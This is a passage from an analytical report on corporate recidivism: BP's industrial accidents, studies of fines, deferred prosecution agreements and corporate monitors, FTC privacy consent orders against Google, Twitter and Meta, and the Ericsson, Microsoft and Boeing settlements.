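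| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | 11 | BP's own well, drilled from Transocean's rig | Well sealed in 2010 |
| Toledo, 2022 | 2 | Also through Sohio, in 1987 | Sold in 2023 |

The number of accidents is weaker evidence of a bad culture than it seems. Suppose ten oil companies of BP's size were equally careful and each averaged one major accident every ten years. The chance that a particular company would have five or more between 2000 and 2022 is about 8%, but the chance that at least one of the ten would is more than 50%. People study BP because of its accidents, so some of its record may be bad luck.

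The resemblance between the accidents is better evidence. Investigators at Grangemouth and Texas City, and the Baker panel, all criticised BP for judging major hazards by injury rates. At Texas City and Toledo, managers had failed to act on earlier incidents involving the same equipment. Head office set budgets and targets for all these businesses, so it could plausibly have caused the same weaknesses in several places. However, investigators tend to look for faults that their predecessors found, and other companies may have had the same faults.

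Inherited equipment explains only part of the record. BP could fairly say in 2005 that Amoco had built and neglected much of Texas City. That explanation does not apply to Grangemouth, which was BP's own, or to Toledo, where BP had been in charge for 35 years. From 2008 BP owned Toledo jointly with Canada's Husky, but the workers were BP employees and followed BP's procedures.

BP's use of contractors also complicates the Deepwater Horizon case. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement that failed to seal the well. The presidential commission thought the faults were common across the offshore industry. If so, another oil company using the same contractors might have had a similar accident, which makes BP's earlier record less useful for predicting this one.

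The differences between refineries are the strongest evidence that BP did not have a single culture. Cherry Point had the same owner, head office and injury targets as Toledo, yet the Baker panel found a much healthier workplace there. Local managers and relations with staff evidently made a large difference. BP's head office seems to have done more to let weak sites stay weak than to make every site dangerous.

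BP may also have improved after 2010. It had four of the accidents in the table in the 11 years to 2010 and one in the next 12. If the earlier rate had continued, BP would have had about a 7% chance of having no more than one in the later period. Some of the fall must be regression to the mean, and BP had less exposure after it sold Texas City and its Alaskan oilfields.

Those sales separated BP's record from the plants where it arose. The Chemical Safety Board addressed its recommendations on the Toledo fire to the refinery's new owner, a subsidiary of the Canadian company Cenovus, and made none to BP. The deaths remain on BP's record, but the alarms, pipes and many of the habits that contributed to the fire stayed at the refinery. Anyone assessing the refinery now needs its history under BP as well as the new owner's record elsewhere. For BP itself, how its head office treats warnings from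 the sites it still runs should carry more weight.

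## Do fines, settlements and outside monitors change later conduct?

BP paid large penalties after Texas City and then had further serious accidents, but nobody knows how it would have behaved without the penalties. If a punishment changes a company, its earlier record becomes a poorer guide to its future conduct. Two companies with identical offences might then need different forecasts if one only paid a fine and the other also had to accept an outside monitor for three years.

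Comparing penalized companies with others is difficult because the authorities don't hand out penalties at random. Suppose prosecutors send monitors to companies that average ten violations a year and leave alone companies that average five. If the monitors cut violations from ten to eight while the other companies stay at five, the monitored companies will still have more violations, and a simple comparison will make the monitors look harmful. Researchers therefore often compare changes instead of levels, in this case a drop of two violations a year against no drop. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting gap between the groups, but not a temporary one. If prosecutors picked the monitored companies after an unusually bad period, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

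### Fines

The economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the likely penalty. Lund and Sarin (2021) explain in *Corporate Crime and Punishment* that, under his theory, a fine should equal the harm an offence does to society, increased to allow for offenders who are not caught. If an offence does $10 million of harm and the authorities catch one offender in five, the fine should be $50 million.

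The US federal sentencing guidelines base a company's fine on the seriousness of the offence and the company's culpability, which includes its past misconduct, and reduce it for cooperation or an effective compliance programme. They don't increase the fine to reflect the chance that a company escapes punishment. Shareholders also bear most of the fine, while the employees who broke the law may already have earned higher pay or a promotion by doing so.

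Lund and Sarin studied 384 federal prosecutions of public companies from 2001 to 2018, including cases that ended in deferred or non-prosecution agreements. They defined a repeat offender as a company prosecuted more than once in that period, and found a steep rise in repeat offending across all industries. Repeat offenders paid about twice as much on average as other companies, but they were so much larger that their fines were a smaller share of their revenue and stock-market value.

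Some of the rise would have appeared even if no company had changed its behaviour. A count that starts in 2001 leaves out earlier cases, so no company can be a repeat offender on its first case that year. If every company had a steady 2% chance of prosecution each year, 29% of those prosecuted in 2018 would have had an earlier case since 2001.

The fines' small size relative to revenue doesn't prove that bigger fines would work, either. Large companies have more chances to offend, and a fine based on the harm from one offence will usually be small relative to their revenue. Company size alone could therefore produce both repeat offending and low relative fines. Lund and Sarin argue that fines should generally rise with company size because large companies can do more harm and must spend more on compliance, though they accept that this isn't always true.

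The bank HSBC is a weak example of penalties failing, although it has been cited as one. In 2012 HSBC admitted helping drug cartels to launder money and agreed to pay $1.9 billion. It later reached two more agreements with prosecutors, paying more than $100 million over fraud in currency trading and $192 million for helping American clients evade tax. But the currency fraud took place in 2010 and 2011, and the tax offences ended in 2010, so the 2012 penalty could not have prevented either. The later cases show how much misconduct was still undiscovered in 2012, but are little evidence of how the bank responded to its punishment.

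Lund and Sarin also looked for evidence that depends less on prosecutors' choices. They found that banks' reports of suspicious activity by their own insiders, consumers' complaints about financial companies and whistleblowers' tips to the SEC all increased during the 2010s. People may have become more willing to report, although complaints about mortgages fell after July 2016 while other kinds rose. *Building Better Compliance*, a published response, supports the search for such data because a year without enforcement cases could mean that every company obeyed the law or that none did. However, these totals can't show whether the companies that paid fines behaved better afterwards.

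Hunter followed individual companies and found that a fine for a first pollution offence in England made no measurable difference to reoffending. But if regulators fined the companies most likely to reoffend, the fines may have reduced their reoffending to the same rate as that of companies that weren't fined.

### Does a second offence cost more?

Courts usually punish repeat offenders more heavily, but investors and business partners may react less strongly the second time. In the working paper *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010) compared 141 companies that restated their earnings once with 141 similar companies that did so more than once. They found that companies faced milder penalties for a repeated restatement than for a first one. They think the first restatement lowers outsiders' expectations, so the second surprises them less.

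One simpler explanation is that after a first restatement, a company's share price may already reflect the risk of another. The second restatement may also fix a smaller error or finish correcting the same accounts. The repeat group also includes only companies that survived their first scandal. Because a restatement can follow an honest mistake, the result may not apply to crimes.

Companies also faced milder penalties if they replaced their chief executive before announcing the restatement, but only if the replacement came from outside the company. Moore and colleagues suggest that the departing executive takes some of the blame. This result is about how others treat the company, so it gives no reason to expect better conduct under the new chief executive. They also cite a 1997 study by Baucus and Baucus, which concluded that poor business results after a first conviction did not seem to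 deter later offences.

### Convictions and settlements

A criminal conviction can hurt a company more than a fine, because the company may lose government contracts, clients or the licences it needs to operate. In 1992 Simpson and Koper published a study of 38 companies charged with serious antitrust offences between 1928 and 1981. They tested whether civil, criminal and administrative cases had different effects on reoffending, allowing for changes in the law and in the economic condition of each company and its industry.

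One study found some signs that guilty verdicts and the change of antitrust crimes from misdemeanours to felonies reduced reoffending, but the results varied with how the analysis was designed. The evidence on felonies is especially thin because Congress changed the law only at the end of 1974, and cartels often run for years before being discovered. Industry characteristics had a much stronger effect than punishment. For a company convicted of price-fixing, a forecaster may therefore learn more from conditions in its industry than from its punishment.

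A deferred or non-prosecution agreement avoids these side effects. It usually lasts two or three years and requires specific reforms, though some companies break the terms. After a guilty plea, prosecutors generally let the company decide what to change.

Shirley (2023), in *Crime and Punishment*, compared 127 agreements with 85 guilty pleas by US public companies between 2001 and 2018. She measured how each company's yearly risk of several kinds of trouble changed after its first settlement. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

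| Type of trouble | After an agreement | After a guilty plea | Chance of so large a gap if both had the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that federal prosecutors pursued | −14 | +2 | 4% |
| SEC action over false accounts | −8 | 0 | 12% |
| Violation of other regulations | +7 | 0 | 12% |
| Restatement involving fraud, irregularities or the SEC | +3 | +6 | 31% |

Shirley concludes that agreements can deter serious misconduct but not ordinary regulatory violations. But only the difference in federal crimes is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it may reflect the type of offence rather than the settlement. Prosecutors used agreements in 93 of 111 cases of financial crime, such as bribery and fraud, but took guilty pleas in 30 of 34 environmental cases.

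When Shirley looked only at financial crimes, the gap in later federal crimes disappeared. The risk fell by 18 points after agreements and by 21 after guilty pleas, although there were too few pleas for a precise estimate. Regulatory violations rose more after pleas (15 points) than after agreements (9 points), the opposite of the pattern in the full sample. The result for false accounts held up better. The risk of SEC action fell by 10 points after agreements and rose by 8 after pleas, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

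Some fall in federal crimes was almost guaranteed, because every company in the study had committed at least one before its first settlement. The size of the fall also depends on how long the original crime lasted. A bribery scheme can run for years while a chemical spill may last a day, so a company caught bribing officials tends to have more years of crime before its settlement, which leaves room for a larger fall. Shirley claims only an association between the type of settlement and later conduct, since prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing one type over the other.

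Her comparison is still more informative than a raw count of failures, such as the one in Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* (2019). That report listed 38 companies that faced further federal criminal enforcement after a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, 24 of which received at least one more such agreement. Public Citizen concluded that these agreements don't prevent repeat offending. The count shows that they don't always prevent it, but not whether the same companies would have offended less after a conviction.

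Shirley also tested whether agreements worked better if they required a compliance programme, a compliance officer or a monitor. None of these requirements had a detectable effect on later federal crimes. But later federal criminal cases are rare, so a study that counts violations of every kind is more likely to detect a modest benefit.

### What happens while a monitor is present

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) studied monitors in this way in *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*. Monitors check compliance and recommend changes, and the company pays them. The drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb accepted a monitor in 2005 to settle a securities fraud case. Its managers could read the monitor's quarterly reports only after the Justice Department had reviewed them. The monitor later uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

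Gallo and colleagues collected 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that public companies made with the Justice Department between 2001 and 2019. Of these, 59 required a monitor, for an average of 31 months. Foreign bribery was the most common reason, in 27 cases.

Companies with monitors had generally committed more serious misconduct. They paid larger penalties, and a smaller share of their directors were independent of management (74%, compared with 82% at the other companies). Prosecutors demanded board changes from 78% of them, compared with 40% of the rest. Companies that had reported their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to get a monitor than otherwise similar ones. Size, debt and profitability made little difference to whether a company got one.

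Prosecutors thus seem to send monitors to the companies they trust least, which could make monitors look ineffective even if they work. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar companies that received different terms because some administrations favoured monitors more than others did.

The researchers then counted each company's violations in the Violation Tracker database. The average company had 46 between 2000 and 2019, and more than 60% of all violations concerned employment or environmental law. The study therefore tests whether a monitor improves a company's conduct in general, including in areas with little connection to the original offence.

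While a monitor was present, companies had 18% to 25% fewer violations than if they had followed the same trend as companies without one. Gallo and colleagues translate this into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they apply the percentages to all 46 of a company's violations over 20 years. At the average rate, a company would have about six violations in 31 months, so the monitor would prevent about 1 to 1.5.

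The effect did not clearly last after the monitor left. The main estimate was 9% fewer violations, too small to distinguish from zero, and the data are consistent with anything from about 26% fewer to 12% more. Gallo and colleagues describe this as a return to earlier levels. That is the most natural reading, but a modest lasting benefit is possible.

Companies with monitors still had fewer violations during the monitor's stay when the researchers matched them with companies without monitors on size, penalties and board independence, and separately on the wording of their agreements. The researchers also calculated that unmeasured differences between the two groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole effect.

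Timing also weakens the evidence that monitors reduce violations. In one matched comparison, companies that later received monitors already had about 17% fewer violations between the original offence and the agreement, which means that much of the improvement came before the monitors started. A second matching method showed no such early fall.

Regulators might inspect a company less often when they know a monitor is watching it. Gallo and colleagues found no significant drop in inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency. Among companies that the agency had inspected at least once, they estimated about 23% fewer inspections during the monitor's stay, roughly the same size as the fall in violations, though the drop in inspections could be due to chance. Inspections stayed about 20% lower after the monitor left, so changes in inspection can't easily explain why violations went back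 up.

The timing of the violations is uncertain because Violation Tracker doesn't give the year of the misconduct. Shirley, who used the same database, estimated that punishment usually comes two to four years after misconduct ends, and moved each violation back two years to allow for this. Gallo and colleagues describe no such adjustment. Some violations they counted during the monitor's term may therefore have happened before it began, and some they counted afterwards may have happened during it.

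### Talking about compliance

The researchers also examined whether monitors changed what companies treat as normal behaviour. They analysed transcripts of calls in which executives discuss results with investors, using only the question-and-answer part because executives can't fully script it. They used a language model to identify words that tend to appear near "ethics" and "compliance", then scored each company by the weighted share of those words in its calls.

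Scores rose by about a quarter while a monitor was present. Gallo and colleagues' estimates don't show a decline after the monitor left, although they say there was one. Compared with companies without monitors, the increase was 0.26 points during the monitor's stay and 0.27 afterwards, though the second figure was less precise and not statistically significant.

Executives may have kept talking about compliance while violations went back up. The measure can't distinguish a real change in habits from a change in vocabulary, and investors are likely to ask about a monitor when a company has one. Gallo and colleagues argue that better norms caused the fall in violations, but their published estimate of that indirect effect is positive, which would ordinarily mean more violations.

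Monitors who had done the job before or who stayed longer left a more lasting increase in talk about compliance. Neither experience nor length of stay had a detectable effect on violations, but with only 59 monitors the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

Cost gives managers a reason to drop the reforms later. The researchers estimate that a typical monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million. Companies that had monitors also applied for fewer patents afterwards than similar companies. Managers may have become more cautious about new projects, although patents are only a rough measure of innovation.

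In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026), the law professor Veronica Root Martinez argues that monitors must change a company's culture if that culture caused the misconduct. Some already try to, including Volkswagen's monitor after the diesel scandal. But most monitors are lawyers, even when the failure was in engineering or finance. In Gallo and colleagues' sample, 72% of monitors were former prosecutors. Root Martinez suggests teams that also include experts in the industry and in how organisations behave. The idea is sensible, especially for technical failures, but she offers no evidence that such teams produce longer-lasting results.

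### Reforms that outlast the agreement

Some other terms of the agreements were associated with good conduct for longer than monitors were. The table converts Gallo and colleagues' main estimates into percentages. Each row compares companies that had a given term in their agreements with companies that did not.

| Term of the agreement | Between the offence and the agreement | While the agreement ran | After it ended |
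|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 6% fewer violations | 23% fewer | 9% fewer |
| Changes to the board | 7% fewer | 19% fewer | 15% fewer |
| Changes to accounting or internal controls | 19% fewer | 26% fewer | 26% fewer |

The new controls can't explain most of the gap in the last row, the most impressive-looking result, because those companies were already doing much better before their agreements began. The result for board changes is more promising, because most of the improvement came after the agreement and then lasted. The 15% figure is only weakly significant, though it rose to 24% when the researchers matched similar companies. The board result also fits Simpson and Koper's later finding that antitrust offending tended to fall after a change in top management. But prosecutors may have demanded new directors mainly at companies that were ready to change.

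### Adjusting the forecast

To forecast violations at a company with a monitor, one can take the company's own earlier rate and subtract about a fifth until the monitor leaves, usually after two or three years. If the company averaged ten violations a year, that means about eight with a monitor and nine or ten afterwards. A required change to the board might justify a reduction of 10% or 15% that lasts for some years after the agreement ends, although the evidence for this is weaker.

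A company's industry and its violations since the settlement are more useful than the penalty for forecasting whether it will reoffend. Paying a fine is not a good enough reason to lower the forecast, and neither is the choice between a guilty plea and a deferred prosecution agreement. Accounting fraud may be an exception to the second point, because agreements have the better record there.

Because punishment lags behind misconduct, a company's clean record in the first year after its monitor leaves may only mean that investigators haven't finished. Outsiders may need to wait three or four years from that point to see whether the company has resumed its misconduct.

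## How often do companies break the consent orders they sign?

A consent order can bind a company for twenty years, though a monitor usually leaves after two or three. Breaking the order is often a worse sign than committing another offence, because the company's managers had agreed in writing to a specific duty and knew that an agency might check.

Jennings (2021) points out in *Follow-up Enforcement* that standard settlements combine a general promise to obey the law with mechanical tasks, such as hiring a compliance officer who reports to the board's audit committee. A company breaks the general promise by reoffending. It can also breach the settlement by never hiring the officer, which violates a plain instruction but may do less harm than a new offence.

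### From order to penalty

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices in the United States, including false promises about privacy. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead it negotiates a consent order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further deception and requires a privacy or security programme. The company sends compliance reports to the FTC and typically pays an outside firm to assess the programme every two years.

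If FTC staff find evidence of a breach, the commissioners vote on whether they have "reason to believe" the company broke the law and whether a case would serve the public interest. They can then refer the case to the Justice Department, which files a complaint in federal court. Companies often settle at that point by paying a civil penalty and accepting stricter terms, so many cases end without a court deciding whether the company broke the order.

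The FTC can also try to change an order when the facts or the law have changed, or when it thinks the public interest requires it. It issues an "order to show cause", which gives the company a chance to argue against the new terms. Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote as a commissioner that changing an order is not enforcement, because it can't compel a company to obey the order.

When a company breaks a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors can extend the agreement, demand more money or bring the charges they had held back.

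### Counting breaches

No US agency publishes the share of its orders that companies break. The closest substitute is Public Citizen's count of 535 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with companies between 1992 and mid-2019. Prosecutors punished a breach in only seven of them, about 1%. They extended the agreement in four cases and prosecuted the company in three.

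Public Citizen thinks prosecutors let many other breaches pass. It found 12 companies that faced new federal criminal enforcement before an agreement expired and nine more that faced it within 18 months afterwards. Prosecutors penalised none of them for a breach. Adding these 21 cases to the seven punished breaches raises the rate to about 5%.

Some of the 21 may not have broken their agreements, because a new case can concern conduct from before the company signed, as HSBC's currency fraud did. Other breaches will have gone undetected. Jennings cites an estimate by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that only one in three frauds at US public companies comes to light. If breaches are equally hard to detect, a known rate of 5% would imply a true rate of about 15%.

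The best-known count covers Wall Street. In November 2011, *New York Times* reporter Edward Wyatt examined 15 years of SEC enforcement and found at least 51 cases in which the agency concluded that a firm had broken an anti-fraud law it had promised not to break, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The cases involved 19 firms. Bank of America and Citigroup had six each, and Merrill Lynch and UBS had five each, according to *Wall Street's Recidivists* (2011), a blog post that reproduced the newspaper's figures.

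These firms had promised to obey laws that already applied to them, so the count measures repeat offending more than breaches of a new obligation. It also leaves out firms that made the same promise and kept it, so the 19 could be most of the firms that signed or a small minority. The count doesn't adjust for the size of the firms either.

Companies risked little by breaking these promises. Judge Jed Rakoff observed in 2011 that the SEC had not tried to enforce such a promise against a financial institution for at least ten years. The New York Times reported in February 2012 that the SEC had also granted banks 350 waivers in a decade from restrictions that normally follow a fraud case, according to CJR's *NYT With More on the SEC's Soft Touch With Big Banks* (2012). JPMorgan Chase obtained at least 22 waivers while settling six fraud cases in 13 years, partly by citing its "strong record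 of compliance with securities laws".

In a later count, from 2022, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 34 companies that had settled bribery or fraud cases in the previous two decades and then broken the law again. It also counted at least 265 companies that had settled corruption cases in 30 countries. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 13%, but the first includes companies that settled fraud cases and the second may not. Some companies may also have reoffended after their settlements had expired and no longer bound them.

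To calculate a true breach rate, researchers would need a list of every order, including the uneventful ones, and how long each had run. Ten breaches among 200 orders is a much higher rate if the orders have run for one year than if they have run for 20. Researchers would also need the dates of the misconduct, the full assessment reports and the suspected breaches that agencies investigated and dropped. Much of this is confidential. Congressional auditors found in 2009 that even the Justice Department had no measures for judging whether its agreements with companies worked.

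### Why agencies seldom check

Jennings blames agencies' incentives for their lack of follow-up. Their lawyers build reputations on new cases and large penalties, and checking an old settlement takes time away from both. If they find a breach, they may need approval from senior officials to act, and courts require them to treat the company fairly before cancelling a deal. Prosecutors also hesitate to revive criminal charges because doing so could hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong.

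Prosecutors can instead extend the supervision, which Jennings thinks only postpones the hard decision. Deutsche Bank admitted in 2022 that it had been late in telling the Justice Department about new allegations of wrongdoing. ICIJ reports that prosecutors responded by keeping the bank's monitor in place for nearly another year.

A company gets a penalty discount for reforms before they have been tested. In an example from Jennings, a company facing a $100 million penalty receives $25 million off for its compliance programme and for reporting itself, $25 million off for cooperating and $25 million off for reforms. When the company settles, the agency can judge how well it cooperated, but not whether the reforms will prevent another offence. Jennings would withhold the discount for reforms until the company had met measurable targets. The agency would then have to look for small violations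 instead of waiting for a large one.

He argues from incentives and examples, and did not measure how often agencies check. He expects the problem to be worse among general prosecutors than among specialist regulators, who know their industries better. Still, his account fits the finding of seven punished breaches in 535 agreements, and it means that an order with no recorded breach may never have been checked.

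### Google, Twitter and Facebook

Within about a decade, the FTC accused three large technology companies of breaking privacy orders. Google denied liability, and the other two settled without admitting the allegations.

| Company | Order | Alleged breach began | Penalty announced | Penalty | Share of previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | Within 3 months | August 2012 | $22.5 million | 0.06% |
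| Facebook | August 2012 | After 4 months | July 2019 | $5 billion | 9% |
| Twitter | March 2011 | After about 2 years | May 2022 | $150 million | 3% |

Google signed its order after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises when it launched a social network called Buzz. The order barred Google from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their data. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings would block its advertising cookies, the small files that track people from site to site. But for several months in 2011 and 2012, according to the FTC, Google used an exception in those settings to place a temporary cookie, which then let Safari accept the advertising cookies.

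Google replied that the FTC was relying on a 2009 help page written before the order and before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. That explanation makes deliberate deception less likely, but it suggests that Google hadn't checked its existing promises against the order it had just accepted. One of the five commissioners, Thomas Rosch, voted against the deal because he doubted that a settlement in which Google denied liability was in the public interest. A court approved the settlement in November 2012.

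Twitter's order came after hackers twice got into its systems, and it barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected users' private information. In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts. The FTC alleged that more than 140 million users supplied one between 2014 and 2019 without being told that advertisers could use it to target them. Twitter's privacy chief said the settlement concerned "a privacy incident disclosed in 2019", according to The Record's *Twitter fined $150 million by FTC for alleged privacy violations* (2022). The new order banned Twitter from profiting from the data and required it to offer ways to secure an account without a phone number.

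Facebook's order prohibited it from misrepresenting its privacy practices, including how much personal information it shared with outsiders, and required a reasonable privacy programme, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*. The FTC alleged that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page warning users that apps used by their friends could collect their data. The apps continued to collect the data. The settlement included new limits on the company and changes to how it made decisions about privacy (FTC, 2019). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised major structural changes.

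In two of the three cases, the alleged breach began within months of the order. These companies seem to have carried on with existing practices that the order should have made them review, rather than reformed and then slipped back, as some companies may have done after their monitors left.

All three made most of their money from advertising, and each practice in dispute helped advertisers or app developers use personal data. The orders restricted what the companies told users but did not change their advertising business. They also covered almost any statement about privacy, across products with hundreds of millions of users, for 20 years. Even a careful company might breach an order that broad, so a breach is weaker evidence of bad character than it would be under a narrow order.

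The outside assessments didn't prevent the breaches either. Twitter's order called for one every two years, but the public learned about the phone numbers from Twitter itself. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough over a two-year period, during which Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

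### The fight over Meta's order

Facebook, now called Meta, is also the only one of the three that the FTC has publicly accused of breaking its replacement order. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the 2020 order that put the $5 billion settlement into effect. A new assessor had found several gaps in Meta's privacy programme. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading parents about whom their children could contact on its Messenger Kids app and of misrepresenting some app developers' access to private data, according to Security Magazine's *FTC proposes ban to stop Meta from sharing data received from minors*.

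The FTC proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta would also have to hold back new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The commissioners voted 3–0 for the proposal. But one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, questioned whether the limits on minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier violations, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* reported.

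Some of the accusations concern conduct before the 2020 order took effect. The alleged Messenger Kids violations ran from December 2017 to July 2019, according to the privacy group EPIC. They may add to the case that Facebook broke its 2012 order, but they can't show that the $5 billion penalty failed to change the company's behaviour. The alleged gaps in the later privacy programme are better evidence of the penalty's effect.

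Meta told the FTC (2024) at a hearing that it "vigorously" disputed the allegations and that the agency had no power to change the order in this way. The commissioners disagreed. An appeals court later revived Meta's separate lawsuit to stop the changes. In April 2026, about three years after the FTC made its accusations, the government asked a federal judge to reject Meta's renewed request to block the changes, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Meta's lawyer has also told a federal judge in Washington that the court there, not the FTC, has exclusive control over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

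### Companies that want their orders ended

X, formerly Twitter, asked the FTC in June 2026 to cancel its 2022 order or end it in 2026. X argued that the company the FTC had punished no longer existed, that everyone responsible had left, and that it had built a world-class privacy programme. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that any offender could then escape oversight by changing its name.

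X has a stronger argument than a change of name, because Elon Musk also replaced most of the staff after buying Twitter in October 2022. If misconduct comes mainly from particular people, Twitter's old record should now count for less. But X still sells advertising, so it has a reason to find new uses for users' data. Its new managers also have a short record of their own.

In 2019 TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, paid $5.7 million over claims that it collected young children's personal information without their parents' consent. The Justice Department sued TikTok in 2024, alleging that it had broken the same children's privacy law and the order from the 2019 case. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $300 million, plus $100 million if a court ended the order early, according to CP24's *U.S. judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* (2026). The government cited changes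 in TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that the judge rejected the deal in September. TikTok was willing to pay $100 million to escape record-keeping and reporting duties that had only about three years left. This suggests that it expected the order to be expensive, whether through compliance work or penalties for a future breach.

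Swift (2026) predicts in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* that other technology companies will probably ask for the same relief if X's petition succeeds. Recorded breaches could then fall simply because fewer companies would have an order to break.

### Ericsson's missing disclosures

The Swedish telecoms company Ericsson broke a much narrower duty. In 2019 it agreed to pay about $1 billion to settle US allegations of bribery in several countries. Its deferred prosecution agreement required it to give prosecutors the evidence they needed and to report other possible bribery. While negotiating the settlement, Ericsson was investigating its own conduct in Iraq, including possible payments to the militant group Islamic State.

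Prosecutors told Ericsson in October 2021 that it had broken the agreement by withholding documents and information. ICIJ and its partners published the Iraq findings in February 2022, and within days the Justice Department notified the company of a second breach, for not disclosing enough about Iraq. Ericsson pleaded guilty in 2023 to the original bribery charges and paid another $207 million. It maintained that its investigations had not found that it paid, or was responsible for paying, any terrorist organisation.

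The Ericsson case is stronger evidence than the FTC cases because Ericsson knew what it had to hand over and admitted the breach. But prosecutors punished it for failing to disclose evidence, not for paying new bribes after 2019. The breach was a good reason to distrust Ericsson's reports about itself, but a weaker reason to expect more bribery. Prosecutors seldom go this far, although they also accused Boeing in 2024 of breaking its agreement.

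### Microsoft's three orders

Microsoft's 1995 settlement with the Justice Department barred it from making computer manufacturers license another product as a condition of getting Windows, but allowed it to develop "integrated products". Two years later, the department accused it of forcing manufacturers to take its Internet Explorer browser with Windows 95 and asked for a fine of $1 million a day. Microsoft replied that the browser was part of Windows.

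The trial judge found the wording too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt but ordered it to offer Windows without the browser. In June 1998 an appeals court overturned that order, ruling that the judge had probably misread the settlement because combining the two products could give users benefits that installing them separately could not. A forecaster who counted the government's 1997 accusation as a breach would have had to remove it the next year.

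Microsoft could comply with the settlement and still break the law. The government had filed a broader case in May 1998, and in 2001 the same appeals court ruled that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly through the way it tied the browser to Windows. The 1997 accusation was therefore a fairly good sign that Microsoft was competing illegally, though a poor one that it had broken its order.

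Microsoft's second American settlement, which a court approved in 2002, created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's staff and source code. Microsoft was so slow to produce accurate technical documents for its competitors that the judge extended parts of the settlement twice. The settlement ended in 2011 without a finding of contempt, so it would appear as a success in a simple count of breaches.

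In Europe, Microsoft broke a much clearer promise. It had agreed in 2009 to show Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers. The screen was missing from an updated version of Windows 7 between May 2011 and July 2012, and about 15 million people never saw it. Microsoft admitted the failure, blamed a technical error and paid a fine of €561 million. The European Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

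The same company thus had one disputed order, one closely watched order with long delays but no recorded breach, and one that it plainly breached. Its general attitude to the law can't explain all of that difference. The wording of each duty and how closely compliance was checked clearly mattered too.

### Orders with no recorded breach

Most consent orders never lead to a public case for violating them. Myspace accepted a 20-year FTC order in 2012 with duties much like Facebook's, and the FTC brought no public case against it for violating the order in the next ten years. Myspace may have obeyed the order, but it had also lost most of its users, so it had less data to misuse and attracted less attention.

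Google also went ten years after its 2012 penalty without another under the same order. In 2019 it paid $170 million over the collection of children's data on YouTube, but the authorities brought that case under the children's privacy law. Google may have become more careful about the promises covered by its order but not about privacy in general, like the factories that began complying with the clause an inspector had cited while breaking others.

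To tell how much a bad record raises the chance of a breach, researchers would have to compare companies with similar orders, products and numbers of users, and check whether the ones that broke their orders had worse records beforehand.

The details of a particular company's order are more useful for forecasting its conduct than any average. An admitted breach of a narrow duty, like Ericsson's, deserves more weight than an unproven claim that a company breached a broad one.

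## What did Boeing do after its 2021 settlement?

In January 2021 the American aircraft maker Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived a regulator about the 737 MAX airliner, and it promised prosecutors a programme to prevent fraud throughout its operations. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of the side of a new 737 MAX in flight. Deceiving a regulator is a different failure from building aircraft badly, so the fraud did not necessarily foreshadow the blowout, and neither failure proves that a company has a weak safety culture. Boeing's record contains evidence of all three problems, and some of that evidence was a much better guide than the rest to what happened in 2024.

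### Boeing's record before the settlement

The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) lists three earlier cases involving Boeing. The company was convicted in 1989 after an employee illegally obtained confidential military planning documents, and it reached a non-prosecution agreement in 2006 over an employee's procurement fraud. Neither case concerned the safety of airliners. The third was a 2015 civil settlement with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft and inspects the factories that build them.

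The 2015 settlement covered 13 FAA enforcement reports on production, certification and the inspection work the FAA delegates to Boeing staff, according to FlightGlobal. AVweb's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement* reported that Boeing had been late with information on equipment that reduces the risk of fuel-tank fires, and had done too little about misshapen fasteners from a supplier. Boeing paid $12 million and promised to meet performance targets over five years.

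Boeing missed some of those targets. The FAA (2021) charged it another $5.4 million, partly because some managers had given too little priority to following the rules. Boeing also paid $1.21 million to settle two cases in which the FAA alleged, among other things, undue pressure on employees doing work the FAA had delegated. The two sides agreed to these terms at the end of December 2020, about a week before Boeing settled the criminal case.

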